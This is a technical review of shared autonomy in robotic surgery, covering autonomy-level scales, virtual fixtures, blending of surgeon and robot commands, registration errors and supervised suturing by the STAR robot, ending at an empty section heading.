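# Shared autonomy and surgeon-copilot designs in robotic surgery

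## Surgical robots and the levels of autonomy

In shared autonomy, a surgeon and a robot divide the work of an operation. The robot may steady or restrict a movement the surgeon is making, or it may carry out a whole step, such as a row of stitches, while the surgeon watches. Most surgical robots in hospitals only copy the movements of the surgeon's hands. Laboratories have built many prototypes that do more, and people who work on them often argue that designs with a surgeon in charge will be safer than robots that operate alone and will reach patients sooner. Judging either claim requires knowing what the surgeon and the robot each do at every moment of an operation, and the field has several conflicting sets of terms for describing this.

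### An ordinary robotic operation

The most widely used surgical robot is da Vinci, which the American company Intuitive Surgical introduced in 2000. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) reports almost 7,000 installed machines and more than 10 million procedures.

The robot's arms stand over the patient on the operating table, each holding a thin instrument or a camera that enters the body through a small cut. The surgeon sits at a console away from the table, watches a three-dimensional picture from the camera and moves a pair of handles. The instrument tips copy the surgeon's hand movements, usually on a smaller scale and without the tremor. An assistant at the bedside swaps instruments and reloads clips. On most of these systems, the surgeon feels little or nothing of the tissue and has to judge by eye how hard an instrument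 is pulling.

In teleoperation, the robot copies the surgeon's hand movements and decides nothing itself. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017) points out that software continually converts the motion of the robot's joints into motion of the tool, so the surgeon never has to think about the joints. But the software has no goal of its own, and the tool stops when the surgeon's hands stop.

Many surgical tasks could be automated, including aiming the camera, holding tissue out of the way, driving needles, tying knots and placing clips. At present the surgeon does nearly all of this by hand. The usual reason for automating some of it, given by Nagy and Haidegger, is that the slow, monotonous parts of an operation take up attention that the surgeon could spend on the critical ones.

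### One clip, placed in four ways

Gallbladder removal is a useful example. A thin tube, the cystic duct, joins the gallbladder to the main bile duct, and a small artery runs close to it. *A Digital Twin Approach for Contextual Assistance for Surgeons* describes how the surgeon clears the surrounding tissue to expose the duct and artery, closes each with several clips, and then cuts them to free the gallbladder. A mistake can spill bile or damage nearby tissue, according to ZME Science. Clipping the main bile duct instead of the cystic duct is particularly serious.

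In teleoperation, the surgeon identifies the duct, decides where the clip should go, steers the clip applier there and squeezes the handle to close the jaws. The robot copies the surgeon's movements, even if the surgeon is heading for the wrong tube.

In shared control, the surgeon and the machine both shape the same movement at the same time. The surgeon still steers the clip applier and closes its jaws. But if someone has outlined the main bile duct on the camera image beforehand, the handles stiffen or the tip slows as the jaws approach the outline. Engineers call this kind of software boundary a virtual fixture or an active constraint. It can make a wrong movement harder, but it will not place a clip if the surgeon lets go.

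Under supervised autonomy, the surgeon marks a spot on the duct and gives the go-ahead, and the robot moves the clip applier, lines up the jaws and closes them. The surgeon watches and can stop the robot or take over. The robot can also start a takeover, the return of control to the surgeon, for instance when its software loses track of the duct.

Under full autonomy, the robot would find the duct, tell it apart from the main bile duct, decide how many clips to use and where to place them, apply them and check the result, with no surgeon supervising.

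Shared autonomy is the umbrella term for shared control and supervised autonomy. SurgRob's *Autonomy for surgical robots* (2017), a blog post that reproduces an influential set of definitions, distinguishes the two by whether the surgeon's control is continuous or discrete. In shared control, such as with a virtual fixture, the surgeon steers the whole time. Under supervised autonomy, the surgeon might mark a spot for the clip and then have nothing to do by hand until the robot finishes or something goes wrong.

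### Who generates, selects, executes and monitors

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes world standards for electrical equipment, offers a finer description in *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), also known as IEC/TR 60601-4-1. This technical report gives manufacturers guidance but imposes no requirements. Its working group began with an older definition, under which a machine is autonomous if it can do its job by relying on its own state and what its sensors detect, with no person stepping in. The group found that this definition covers a good deal of equipment that nobody would call a robot. One of the report's worked examples is the automated defibrillator.

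The report divides what a system does into four functions, each of which a person or a machine can perform. Generating means producing possible ways to reach a goal, selecting means choosing among them, executing means carrying out the choice, and monitoring means keeping track of the patient, the equipment and the progress of the task.

| Design | Generate: where could the clip go? | Select: which spot? | Execute: place the clip | Monitor: is it going well? |
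|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon, through the robot | Surgeon |
| Shared control | Surgeon | Surgeon | Surgeon and robot together | Surgeon; robot for the boundary only |
| Supervised autonomy, surgeon marks the spot | Surgeon | Surgeon | Robot | Surgeon, with some tracking by the robot |
| Supervised autonomy, robot proposes the spot | Robot | Surgeon | Robot | Surgeon and robot |
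| Full autonomy | Robot | Robot | Robot | Robot |

Supervised autonomy has two rows because a robot that places a clip by itself may or may not have determined where the clip should go. The surgeon still makes the selection in both cases.

However, the table holds only for options at one level of detail. When the surgeon marks the spot, the robot still generates and selects the applier's path. Anyone who assigns the four functions therefore has to say whether an option means a surgical decision or a small movement. The IEC report gives three example methods for determining the degree of autonomy (descriptive, binary and weighted). The binary method's yes or no for each function would be too coarse for shared control, since the surgeon and the machine execute the movement jointly.

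Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, object that the IEC report considers only technical measures and neglects the interaction between people and robots. This seems only partly fair. The report has clauses on the operator's awareness of the situation, on reaction time, and on whether the operator can detect a malfunction. It also warns, citing the airline industry, that more autonomy can be a major contributor to a fatal accident, even where autonomy is often added to control risk. But the four functions alone capture none of this. The last column lists "surgeon" whether the surgeon is following every movement of the applier or has stopped paying attention.

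### The scale from 0 to 5

Most of the literature uses a single number instead. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels, and Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues, in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, who trace the idea to the levels of automated driving, later worked the definitions out in detail. With the clip as the example, the levels run like this:

- Level 0, no autonomy: the surgeon alone controls every movement.
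- Level 1, robot assistance: the surgeon keeps continuous control and the machine guides or resists, as the boundary around the bile duct does.
- Level 2, task autonomy: the surgeon specifies where the clip goes and the robot places it.
- Level 3, conditional autonomy: the robot works out where the clip could go, the surgeon chooses or approves, and the robot places it.
- Level 4, high autonomy: the robot plans and carries out a sequence of tasks, such as clearing, clipping and cutting, and revises the plan if necessary, under a surgeon's supervision.
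- Level 5, full autonomy: the robot performs the operation and no surgeon supervises.

ZME Science puts SRT-H, a research robot that clips and cuts the duct and artery of gallbladders from dead pigs, at level 4 autonomy. Attanasio and colleagues found no relevant example of level 5 in surgery. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, still organises the field by these levels.

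The four functions pass to the machine roughly in order as the levels rise, with execution passing at level 2, generation at level 3 and most of selection at level 4. Monitoring has no settled place in this order, but Nagy and Haidegger place it at level 3. At level 2, the surgeon has to recognise and solve anything that goes wrong, while from level 3 upwards the system has to recognise unexpected events and either deal with them or ask the surgeon to take over. The definition that SurgRob reproduces supports this placement, since it allows a level 3 robot to perform a task without close oversight. So a level 3 robot has to be able both to plan and to notice trouble, and a robot that can do one may not be able to do the other.

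The names vary as well. Nagy and Haidegger call level 3 "supervised autonomy", although they also describe the surgeon's supervision as essential at level 2. The term describes the arrangement better in its wider sense, which covers any task that a robot carries out alone while a surgeon watches.

### What "AI copilot" means

Wang, Bai and Ren (2026), in *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery*, define an AI copilot as a surgical assistant at autonomy levels 2 to 3. Their copilot would run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements. The model generates options for moving each instrument and monitors the tissue, the tools and the uncertainty. It executes small, bounded movements, and the surgeon can override it immediately at any time.

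Wang and colleagues divide selection by the size of the decision, which addresses the difficulty about options described above. The surgeon makes task-level choices, such as clipping a particular duct now. The system may choose only among small movements within safety limits approved in advance. The surgeon also keeps the emergency stop and responsibility for task-level decisions. Wang and colleagues add that copilots cannot yet perform an entire operation, so the role covers well-defined subtasks such as holding tissue under tension or stopping a bleed.

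This is a usable definition, and "surgeon copilot" means much the same: an AI assistant that carries out bounded movements or tasks on the surgeon's instruction and that the surgeon can override at any time. But the definition leaves the surgeon's role partly open. Wang and colleagues allow the surgeon to be either "in" or "on" the loop. Engineers normally use "in the loop" for a person who must approve each action and "on the loop" for a person who watches and steps in when needed. Wang and colleagues also write that they are not aiming at levels 4 and 5, but they later recommend reinforcement learning (training by reward) partly because it could move the system toward higher autonomy. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment of its own.

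### Same robot, different level

If the levels were well defined, two people who knew how a robot worked would give it the same number. Often they do not.

In hip and knee replacements, some robots automatically mill the bone to fit the implant. Lee and colleagues put one of them, TSolution One, at level 3, while Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put robotic bone milling at level 4. They largely agree on the facts, since in both accounts the robot cuts the bone using a plan for the individual patient and the surgeon supervises. Lee and colleagues base the level on who makes the plan. Because the planning software designs a procedure around the patient's anatomy, they rank the robot above level 2 machines, which only run preprogrammed actions. Gumbs and colleagues base it on who performs the step that changes the tissue. They therefore put a machine that does the cutting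 at level 4 even if it follows a fixed program, and they place laser eye surgery there for the same reason.

Lee and colleagues' criterion separates machines better than that of *Surgery 4.0*. They and Attanasio and colleagues both place AquaBeam, a robot that removes prostate tissue with a water jet, at level 2 because the surgeon defines what the jet should remove. Under the *Surgery 4.0* criterion, AquaBeam would presumably also rise to level 4, as would almost any robot that cuts on its own, leaving little for levels 2 and 3 to describe. But the level 3 grade for bone milling is also doubtful. Attanasio and colleagues require a level 3 system to update its plan during the task, and they distinguish automatic machines, which make small adjustments and fail when conditions change too much, from autonomous ones, which can make a new plan. Nagy and Haidegger require the system to catch unexpected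 events. TSolution One, as Lee and colleagues describe it, relies on a surgeon to watch the monitor and the cutting tool for problems, so it looks more like level 2 under Nagy and Haidegger's requirement.

The disagreement about da Vinci is simpler, and concerns whether it belongs at level 0 or level 1. Yang and colleagues put teleoperated robots at level 0, even those that scale the surgeon's movements. Attanasio and colleagues put da Vinci there because it takes no part in decisions, and *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* places such robots at level 0 together with open surgery. Gumbs and colleagues put telemanipulation at level 1. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* does too, because the robot helps the surgeon, for example by increasing dexterity, though it stresses in the same passage that the surgeon controls every movement of da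 Vinci. This review takes its levels from Lee and colleagues, whose scale starts at 1, so that is the lowest level it can give a robot under continuous surgeon control.

These classifiers all agree about what da Vinci does, but their different numbering can mislead readers who compare levels across scales. Lee and colleagues find that most robots cleared for sale in the United States are at level 1, while *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* states that most commercial systems are still at level 0. Much of this gap comes from where each scale starts, rather than from a dispute or from progress between the two dates. According to Lee and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" since 2015, on the ground that every cleared system needs the surgeon's direct and continuous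 control and so has no autonomy. That is hard to reconcile with a robot that mills bone while the surgeon watches, or with the IEC report, which states that all medical robots have some degree of autonomy.

Some of the published grades are probably careless. A table of milestones in *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* gives da Vinci level 0 for its approval in 2000 and level 2 for the first removals of tumours at the base of the tongue in 2005, though the surgeon was teleoperating the robot in both cases. The thoracic review describes the level 3 robots as able to perform tasks such as suturing, but the three that Lee and colleagues found at that level mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles.

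A robot's level of autonomy, even when assigned carefully, does not show how hard its task is. A robot that moves pegs on a training board and one that stitches a living bowel could both be at level 2. Nagy and Haidegger therefore add two five-step scales. One grades the surroundings, from training phantoms (artificial models for practice) to living tissue with its natural motion. The other grades the task, from moving pegs through suturing to stopping acute bleeding. Lee and colleagues concede that risk depends on the procedure and that the level of autonomy cannot be used as a measure of risk.

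### Is shared autonomy too loosely defined?

Navab and Jiang (2026), in *Dyadic Partnership*, argue that the concept of shared autonomy is loosely defined and narrow. They say most systems assign roles in advance, with the robot controlling certain directions of movement or a predefined subtask and the clinician controlling the rest. In robotic ultrasound, for instance, the robot keeps the probe in contact with the skin while the clinician steers it along the body. Navab and Jiang see a lack of methods for passing control back and forth smoothly and for recognising what the surgeon intends. They also see no accepted framework for how autonomy should change with the difficulty of the task, uncertainty or the user's confidence. Engineers therefore improvise solutions that do not carry over from one system to the next.

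Two examples support the charge that "shared control" is loosely defined. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review from July 2026, calls da Vinci a shared-control system, although da Vinci is the standard example of teleoperation, in which the robot decides nothing. Attanasio and colleagues use the same term for level 2, which they call "discrete shared control", although at that level the robot alone moves the instruments while it performs its step of the operation.

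Describing systems by the four functions addresses this part of the complaint well. In the ultrasound system, the clinician selects the path and shares its execution with the robot. In da Vinci, the surgeon performs all four functions. If the description also states the size of the option, as Wang and colleagues do, two engineers should be able to agree on it even if they disagree about the level.

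The functions don't specify how control should pass between the robot and the surgeon. If the artery starts to bleed while the robot is lining up a clip, the surgeon must go from monitoring to doing everything. The functions can describe the roles before and after that change, but not how quickly it must happen. They also don't specify whether the robot should stop, slow down or ask the surgeon when it can't reliably identify the cystic duct. A designer has to specify all this separately, so two systems with identical rows in the table could behave very differently in these situations.

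Navab and Jiang propose a partnership in which surgeon and robot share what they know, discuss their plans and agree on what to do, as a step towards full autonomy. Their proposal is an outline for future systems, and as a definition it is no more precise than the one they criticise. It also leaves open who decides if the surgeon and the robot disagree about which tube to clip.

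## Control shared moment by moment

In shared control, a computer processes the surgeon's hand movements many times a second and changes either the motion of the tool or the force the surgeon feels at the handle. Most of the time these adjustments fit the movement the surgeon intends and are hard to notice. Designs differ in what the tool does when the adjustments conflict with that movement, and in how easily the surgeon can override a wrong one.

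Adjustments can be wrong because most of these systems depend on a map of the anatomy. Engineers often build the map from a scan taken before the operation and then line it up with the patient on the table, a step called registration.

### Forbidden regions

Abbott, Marayong and Okamura (2007), in *Haptic Virtual Fixtures for Robot-Assisted Manipulation*, compare a virtual fixture to a ruler, which lets a person draw a line faster and straighter than freehand. They distinguish two kinds of fixture. A forbidden region keeps the tool out of part of the workspace and has no effect until the tool reaches its edge. A guidance fixture helps move the tool along a path or surface and acts the whole time.

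A common way to program a forbidden region, which *Anatomical Mesh-Based Virtual Fixtures for Surgical Robots* (2020) sets out, is to treat it as a limit on each small step of the robot. The software takes the step that the surgeon commands, Δx_d, and finds the permitted step Δx that comes closest to it:

minimise |Δx − Δx_d|, subject to A·Δx ≥ b

For a flat wall, the boundary inequality requires the tool to finish the step on the permitted side. If the tool tip is 0.1 mm from the wall and the surgeon commands a step of 0.3 mm sideways and 0.2 mm toward the wall, the closest permitted step is 0.3 mm sideways and 0.1 mm toward the wall. The tool is then at the wall and can slide along it or move away, but it can't go through, however far the surgeon moves the handle.

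In this version, the boundary overrides the surgeon's commands. *Active Constraints using Vector Field Inequalities for Surgical Robots* (2018) describes such constraints as a safety layer that can keep the tool out of a region even against the commands given to the robot.

The surgeon keeps more control if the wall is only a force on the handle. *A Digital Twin Approach for Contextual Assistance for Surgeons* describes software that keeps an imaginary copy of the tool on the wall's surface when the tool goes through, and connects the copy to the tool with an imaginary spring and damper. The handle's motors then reproduce the pull of the spring. With a spring of 1 newton per millimetre, a surgeon who pushes with 3 newtons gets 3 mm past the wall. There is no force until the tool crosses the wall, so the tool always enters the region slightly before it meets resistance.

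A stiffer spring would reduce the penetration, but Abbott and colleagues point out that too much stiffness makes light, easily moved handles, such as those of da Vinci, unstable. They also found that a spring acting at the handle was better at stopping the surgeon's own commands, while one acting at the tool was better at resisting disturbances to the tool.

Kikuuwe, Takesue and Fujimoto (2008), in *A Control Framework to Generate Nonenergy-Storing Virtual Fixtures*, argue that a surgeon should be able to push deliberately through the wall of a forbidden region whenever the computer can't be fully relied on to place the wall correctly. That seems right for most soft tissue, although a region the tool can enter is arguably not forbidden. Kikuuwe and colleagues also object to spring-like walls, because a spring stores energy and can jerk the tool back toward the wall when the surgeon relaxes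 the grip.

Their alternative behaves like a heavy object on a rough floor. The tool does not move into the region until the surgeon pushes harder than a set yield force. It then moves against a constant resistance and stays where it is when the surgeon stops pushing. With a yield force of 5 newtons, an accidental push of 4 newtons would not move the tool into the region, but a deliberate push of 6 newtons would. The surgeon can also feel that a direction is blocked before the tool has moved. Kikuuwe and colleagues demonstrated the method on two kinds of haptic device but left tests of how well people work with it to future research.

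### Guidance paths

The mathematics of guidance is simplest on a robot that holds the instrument together with the surgeon. Johns Hopkins University's Steady-Hand Robot, which its engineers designed for microsurgery, is an example. Its joints don't give way when someone pushes on them. A sensor measures the force of the surgeon's hand instead, and the motors move the tool at a velocity proportional to that force:

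v = k·f

Under the admittance law with a gain k of 1 mm/s per newton, a push of 2 newtons moves the tool at 2 mm/s. A lighter push moves it more slowly, and the tool stops if the surgeon lets go.

To add guidance, the software chooses a preferred direction and splits the hand force into a part along that direction, f_along, and a part across it, f_across. It then multiplies the part across by a factor c between 0 and 1:

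v = k·(f_along + c·f_across)

Suppose the preferred direction is x, k is 1 mm/s per newton, c is 0.2, and the surgeon pushes with a force of (3, 4) newtons. Without guidance, the tool would move at (3, 4) mm/s, about 53 degrees from the x direction. With guidance, it moves at (3, 0.8) mm/s, about 15 degrees from it. The software removes most of the sideways motion and adds none of its own.

At c = 1 there is no guidance. At c = 0, which engineers call hard guidance, the tool can only move along the preferred direction, even if the surgeon pushes another way. Values in between give soft guidance, where the surgeon can move the tool anywhere but has to push longer or harder to leave the path. On a curved path, the software recalculates the preferred direction as the tool moves, and if the tool is off the path, the software can turn that direction back toward the path.

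Kikuuwe and colleagues identify a weakness in soft guidance, where small sideways forces still move the tool slowly even when the surgeon doesn't intend it to move sideways. In the example above, an unnoticed sideways force of 0.5 newtons would move the tool 1 mm off the path in ten seconds.

Most surgical robots have no force sensor at the handle, so they can't use the admittance law directly. Abbott and colleagues worked around this with a simulated tool. Motors pull the surgeon's handle toward the real tool's position, and the force of this pull replaces the measured hand force in the admittance law. The law determines how the simulated tool moves, and the real tool follows it. They tested this with a pair of small haptic devices, and the user could still move the remote device anywhere.

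Zhang, Zhu and colleagues extend the law to rotation in *Dynamic virtual fixture on the Euclidean group for admittance-type manipulator* (2014). They replace k and c with a six-by-six matrix that has high values for the movements and turns the surgeon should make easily and low values for the rest. They treat position and angle together because an instrument that reaches the right point before it has turned to the right angle could hit something in a narrow space.

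### Blending two commands

Virtual fixtures only shape what the surgeon does. In command blending, the robot has a movement of its own to contribute, and the tool receives a weighted average of the two velocities:

u = (1 − α)·u_surgeon + α·u_robot

At α = 0 the system is teleoperation, and at α = 1 the surgeon's hand has no effect. At any α above zero, the tool can move while the surgeon's hand is still, which cannot happen under the admittance law.

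A designer can fix α in advance or let it vary. It can depend on the robot's confidence in its own plan, so that the robot contributes less when its camera view is poor, or on how clearly the surgeon's movements reveal a goal. Suppose the surgeon is heading for either the cystic duct or the artery, both equally likely at first, and the latest movement is three times as probable for someone aiming at the duct as for someone aiming at the artery. The probability that the surgeon is aiming at the duct is then 75%. A simple rule might set α to 0 at 50%, when neither goal is more likely, and raise it in a straight line to 0.8 at 100%, which would make α 0.4 in this case.

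Surgical prototypes have used related ideas. The systems reviewed in *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) include one that uses "dominance factors" when surgeon and robot share the handling of tissue. Another recognises what the surgeon is doing and changes the speed of an assisting arm according to its confidence.

Averaging two good movements can produce a bad one. Suppose the surgeon steers the tool right at 4 mm/s to get around a blood vessel, while the robot's plan is to go around the other side, moving left at 2 mm/s. At α = 0.5, the tool moves right at 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 mm/s, which is neither the surgeon's movement nor the robot's.

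Blending the surgeon's and robot's movements can also be dangerous. Suppose the vessel is 6 mm wide and lies 5 mm straight ahead, and both plans advance the tool at 2 mm/s, so that it reaches the vessel's depth after 2.5 seconds. By then, the surgeon alone would have moved the tool 10 mm to the right, and the robot alone would have moved it 5 mm to the left. Either movement would clear the vessel, which extends 3 mm to each side. Averaging the two moves the tool only 2.5 mm to the right, so it hits the vessel.

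Changing α smoothly doesn't solve this, because in the example every α between about 0.47 and 0.87 leads into the vessel. At two thirds, the sideways movements cancel and the tool heads for the middle. A robot that gradually raised α as it became more confident would pass through this whole range. The average is safe only if every movement between the two plans is safe too, and that fails whenever there are two ways around an obstacle. A better rule would have the software check whether the plans pass on the same side and, if they don't, drop its own plan or stop.

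Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* that, for robots outside surgery, blending a person's input with an autonomous controller doesn't guarantee movements like those the controller would make alone. They add that blending assumes there is already a controller that does the task well, and that where one exists, teleoperation may no longer be the main difficulty.

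Sha and colleagues' own system keeps the person's command whole and adds a small correction to it: a = a_person + α·a_correction, where α scales only the correction. (Rotations are multiplied instead of added.) If the correction is capped at 1 mm/s, the surgeon in the example still moves right at 3 mm/s or more and clears the vessel easily. They trained the corrections in simulation for threading nuts, meshing gears and inserting pegs, where a person can see what to do but can't align the parts to within a millimetre. However, a robot limited to small corrections can't stop a surgeon who is confidently heading for the wrong duct.

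### Forces on the surgeon's handle

In haptic shared control, the tool follows the surgeon's handle as usual. The controller calculates which way it would steer and drives motors in the handle to push it in that direction. The surgeon feels the push and can follow it or overpower it.

How hard it is for the surgeon to move the handle off the machine's path depends mostly on stiffness, the force the machine applies per millimetre of distance from that path. A surgeon pushing with 2 newtons can hold the handle 10 mm off the path if the stiffness is 0.2 newtons per millimetre, but only 1 mm off if it is 2 newtons per millimetre. A designer who wants the surgeon always to be able to override the machine can also cap the total force it applies.

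The arrangement is closer to blending than it looks. A person's arm also acts somewhat like a spring, pulling the hand toward where the person means it to go. If the arm has stiffness K_s and aims at x_s, and the machine has stiffness K_r and aims at x_r, the handle settles where the two pulls balance:

x = (K_s·x_s + K_r·x_r) / (K_s + K_r)

This is the blending formula for positions, with α = K_r / (K_s + K_r). If the surgeon aims 4 mm to the right and an equally stiff machine has a target 2 mm to the left, the handle settles 1 mm to the right, which is the same averaging fault as before. But the surgeon now feels the push to the left and can tense the arm. With the arm four times as stiff as the machine, the handle settles 2.8 mm to the right. The surgeon can lower α in this way at any moment, but can't when software does the mixing after the hand has moved.

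Not every shared-control design lets the surgeon overpower the robot. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (Zhang, Handwerker and Varga, 2026) describes a system that adds the human's and robot's forces directly at the simulated tool and caps each at 0.04 newtons along each axis. If both push at the cap in opposite directions, the forces cancel. Training may also affect how often the two conflict. Robot controllers trained alongside a simulated partner that was also learning opposed real operators more than controllers trained with a simple spring-like stand-in. The controllers trained with the stand-in were also faster and succeeded in every recorded trial. Only two people took part, and both had also supplied the data for calibrating the link between the handle and the simulation.

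It is also unclear how well people can interpret the forces they feel. Abbott and colleagues ask whether users might confuse forces from the tissue with forces from the fixture. On robots that transmit little or no force from the tissue, the surgeon may feel almost nothing but the guidance. This makes the guidance easier to recognise, but leaves the surgeon with little or no feel of the tissue to check it against.

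### Separate directions for surgeon and machine

The surgeon and the machine can avoid most of these conflicts if each controls different directions of movement. A rigid tool has six degrees of freedom because it can shift along three axes and turn about three. Navab and Jiang describe a robotic ultrasound system that divides control this way. An experimental copilot bronchoscope divides it similarly, with the doctor choosing the direction through the airways and the machine centring the tip.

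In sinus surgery, the surgeon and the software must share control of a single instrument. The surgeon has to guide its tip through a narrow bony passage while keeping the rest of its length away from the bone. *Spatial Motion Constraints in Medical Robot Using Virtual Fixtures Generated by Anatomy* (Li and Taylor, 2004) describes a method that generates constraints on the instrument's motion from a three-dimensional model of the anatomy. The surgeon's hand force drives the tip along a path, and the software calculates joint movements that follow the path while keeping the shaft out of forbidden regions.

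Removing tremor divides the work by speed instead of direction, since the surgeon makes the slow, deliberate movements and the machine suppresses the fast, involuntary ones. The Steady-Hand Robot does this mechanically, because the surgeon's hand rests on something rigid that moves slowly. A robot with a separate console can slow or smooth the tool's movement in software, but Abbott and colleagues note that its light handle steadies the surgeon's hand less effectively.

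The most common case in research is a robot guiding the camera while the surgeon works the instruments. This was the subject of 69% of the 32 studies of robotic assistants that Colan and colleagues reviewed. In one of them, surgeons took about as long as usual, but their instruments spent significantly less time out of view. Camera guidance is a borderline case of shared control because the camera has its own arm. But the surgeon judges every hand movement by the camera's picture, so a camera that moves at the wrong moment disturbs the surgeon's control of the instruments.

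When the surgeon and the machine control separate directions of motion, each has full control of its own. The surgeon doesn't have to push against the machine, but also can't correct it slightly by pressing on the handle. A surgeon who disagrees with the depth the machine has set, for example, has to take over that direction entirely.

### When the map is wrong

A map can mislead these systems in three ways. The software may have mistaken one structure for another. The map may be correct but misaligned with the patient's anatomy, which is called registration error. Or the map and its alignment may have been right at the start of the operation, but the tissue has moved since.

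Misidentifying the anatomy is the worst of these, because the assistance works perfectly but serves the wrong goal. If the software mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct, a forbidden region protects the wrong tube and a guidance path leads to the one the surgeon must not clip. In blending, the robot can assign a very high probability to the cystic duct as the surgeon's goal and still be wrong about which tube that is. Similarly, a machine that controls centring will centre the tool on the wrong opening.

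Registration error affects the designs differently. Suppose the whole map is 3 mm too far to the left.

If the forbidden region around a duct is shifted 3 mm to the left, the wall blocks 3 mm of harmless tissue on that side and leaves the duct's right edge exposed by the same amount. The surgeon will notice the error on the left when the tool stops for no visible reason, but nothing signals the error on the right. Being able to override the wall doesn't help on the right, because there is no wall there, and a surgeon who relies on the boundary may be less careful on that side than they would be without it.

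A guidance path that is 3 mm off is easier to detect because the surgeon can see the tool heading for the wrong spot. With hard guidance, the surgeon can correct the error only by switching the guidance off. With soft guidance at c = 0.2, a sideways push of 4 newtons takes nearly four seconds to cover the 3 mm, compared with less than one second without guidance. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues cite registration error and differences in anatomy as reasons to let a robot yield to the surgeon's hand.

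When registration error puts the mapped target 3 mm from the real one, blending at α = 0.5 leaves the tool halfway between them, 1.5 mm off, if the surgeon steers toward the real target and the robot toward the mapped one with equal strength. The surgeon has to aim past the real target to hit it. The same happens in haptic shared control with equal stiffness, though there the surgeon can feel the pull. Where the machine alone controls a direction, the full 3 mm error goes into that direction. The remedy is to give the machine directions it can control from live measurements. For example, a robot that keeps an ultrasound probe in contact with the skin by measuring force doesn't need a map to do so, so registration error can't affect that contact.

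People can work with wrong guidance to some extent. Abbott and colleagues had users of the Steady-Hand Robot follow a curve with hard, soft or no guidance. To imitate misplaced guidance, they also had users reach a target off the curve or steer around an area that the curve crossed. Stronger guidance made users more accurate when they followed the curve, but significantly slower and slightly less accurate when they had to leave it.

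Most of the direct evidence on errors in the guidance comes from remote maintenance of fusion power plants. *Co-operation and haptic assistance for tele-manipulated control over two asymmetric slaves* (van Oosterhout, 2018) describes an experiment in which 14 people put a peg into a hole with guidance forces that were either accurate or consistently off. The errors made little or no difference to most of the task but worsened the insertion, where the peg can jam. In another experiment, 12 pairs of people mounted a heavy load with a robot arm that bent as they worked. The bending caused a varying error in the guidance, but the guidance still helped. *Haptic shared control improves hot cell remote handling despite controller inaccuracies* reports that guidance helped even when it was 7.5 mm off.

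These results are encouraging for haptic guidance, but they transfer poorly to surgery. A maintenance task is mostly movement through free space, where a few millimetres hardly matter. In surgery, the last few millimetres, which correspond to inserting the peg, are usually the critical part. A 7.5 mm error near the gallbladder could guide the instrument to the wrong tube.

The peg experiment also tested whether a better sense of touch helps operators deal with bad guidance, by varying how faithfully the handle reproduced contact forces. *Haptic Shared Control in Tele-Manipulation* (van Oosterhout, Wildenbeest and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report of the same experiment, found no evidence that more faithful forces helped operators detect or cope with errors in the guidance.

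Registration becomes less accurate when tissue moves during the operation. Imperial College London's *Active constraints for robot-assisted neurosurgery* describes bone as an uncharacteristically rigid setting for these methods, and bone surgery is where robots with boundaries have reached patients. Soft tissue shifts and changes shape as the surgeon handles it, so the boundary has to move with it, and any delay causes a position error. If the tissue moves at 20 mm/s and the boundary lags by a tenth of a second, the boundary is 2 mm out of place.

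Zhang, Zhu and colleagues have the robot compensate for tissue motion. Their controller adds a second term to the admittance law, so the tool's velocity combines the surgeon's hand input with a component that follows the tissue. The surgeon can then work as if the surface were still. In tests on a simulated pulsating sphere, used in place of a beating heart, the controller improved human-robot cooperation at up to about six pulsations a second. It also makes tracking errors more serious, because the tool moves by itself whenever the software estimates that the tissue has moved.

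Other groups rebuild the boundary from a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view. *Forbidden region virtual fixtures from streaming point clouds* does this for changing scenes in general. In *Proof of Concept Implementation of Forbidden Region Dynamic Active Constraints*, Cui and Rodriguez Y Baena tested the idea on a deforming phantom of the aorta, and their system gave timely corrective guidance when the tool entered the forbidden region. But blood or an instrument can block the camera's view of the tissue, and even a clear view covers only the surface. If the bile duct lies under fat, the software has to estimate the duct's position from how the fat has moved.

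## Tasks handed to the robot under supervision

Under supervised autonomy, the robot keeps moving when the surgeon's hands are still. A mistake therefore continues until the surgeon notices it and acts, or an automatic limit stops the tool. The surgeon can intervene before the task, between its steps or during a movement, and can see different errors at each point.

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), a research robot that sews two cut ends of bowel together, includes most of these points of control. One arm holds a motorised suturing tool and another holds a set of cameras. In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (2022), Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues describe a version that works through small openings in the abdomen, which they tested on phantoms and live pigs.

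### Approving the plan

STAR locates the bowel using fluorescent markers that the surgical team places on its corners. When the operator asks for a plan, the software waits for a pause in the breathing motion, measures the surface of the tissue in three dimensions and lays out stitches 3 mm apart between the markers. It offers one plan with even spacing and another with extra stitches at the corners to prevent leaks. The operator chooses one, and the robot begins stitching.

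The software also predicts collisions. It fits a box the shape of the tool over each planned stitch, then counts the tissue points that the tool would hit and those that would sit correctly in its jaws. If the number of hits is more than 80% of the number in the jaws, the software warns the operator, who can ask for a new plan. A plan can therefore involve some contact without triggering a warning.

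A surgeon who reviews a plan before approving it can catch errors that are visible before the robot moves, such as a row of stitches in the wrong place or a clip planned for the wrong duct. Approval can't catch mistakes the surgeon would also make or anything that goes wrong later. On the phantoms, 20 of STAR's 118 stitches needed correcting even though the operator had approved the plans. Saeidi and colleagues attribute the corrections to small planning errors, errors in positioning the tool, corners that were hard to reach and shallow bites of tissue. A planning error of a millimetre or two is probably hard to see on a screen.

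### Approving each step

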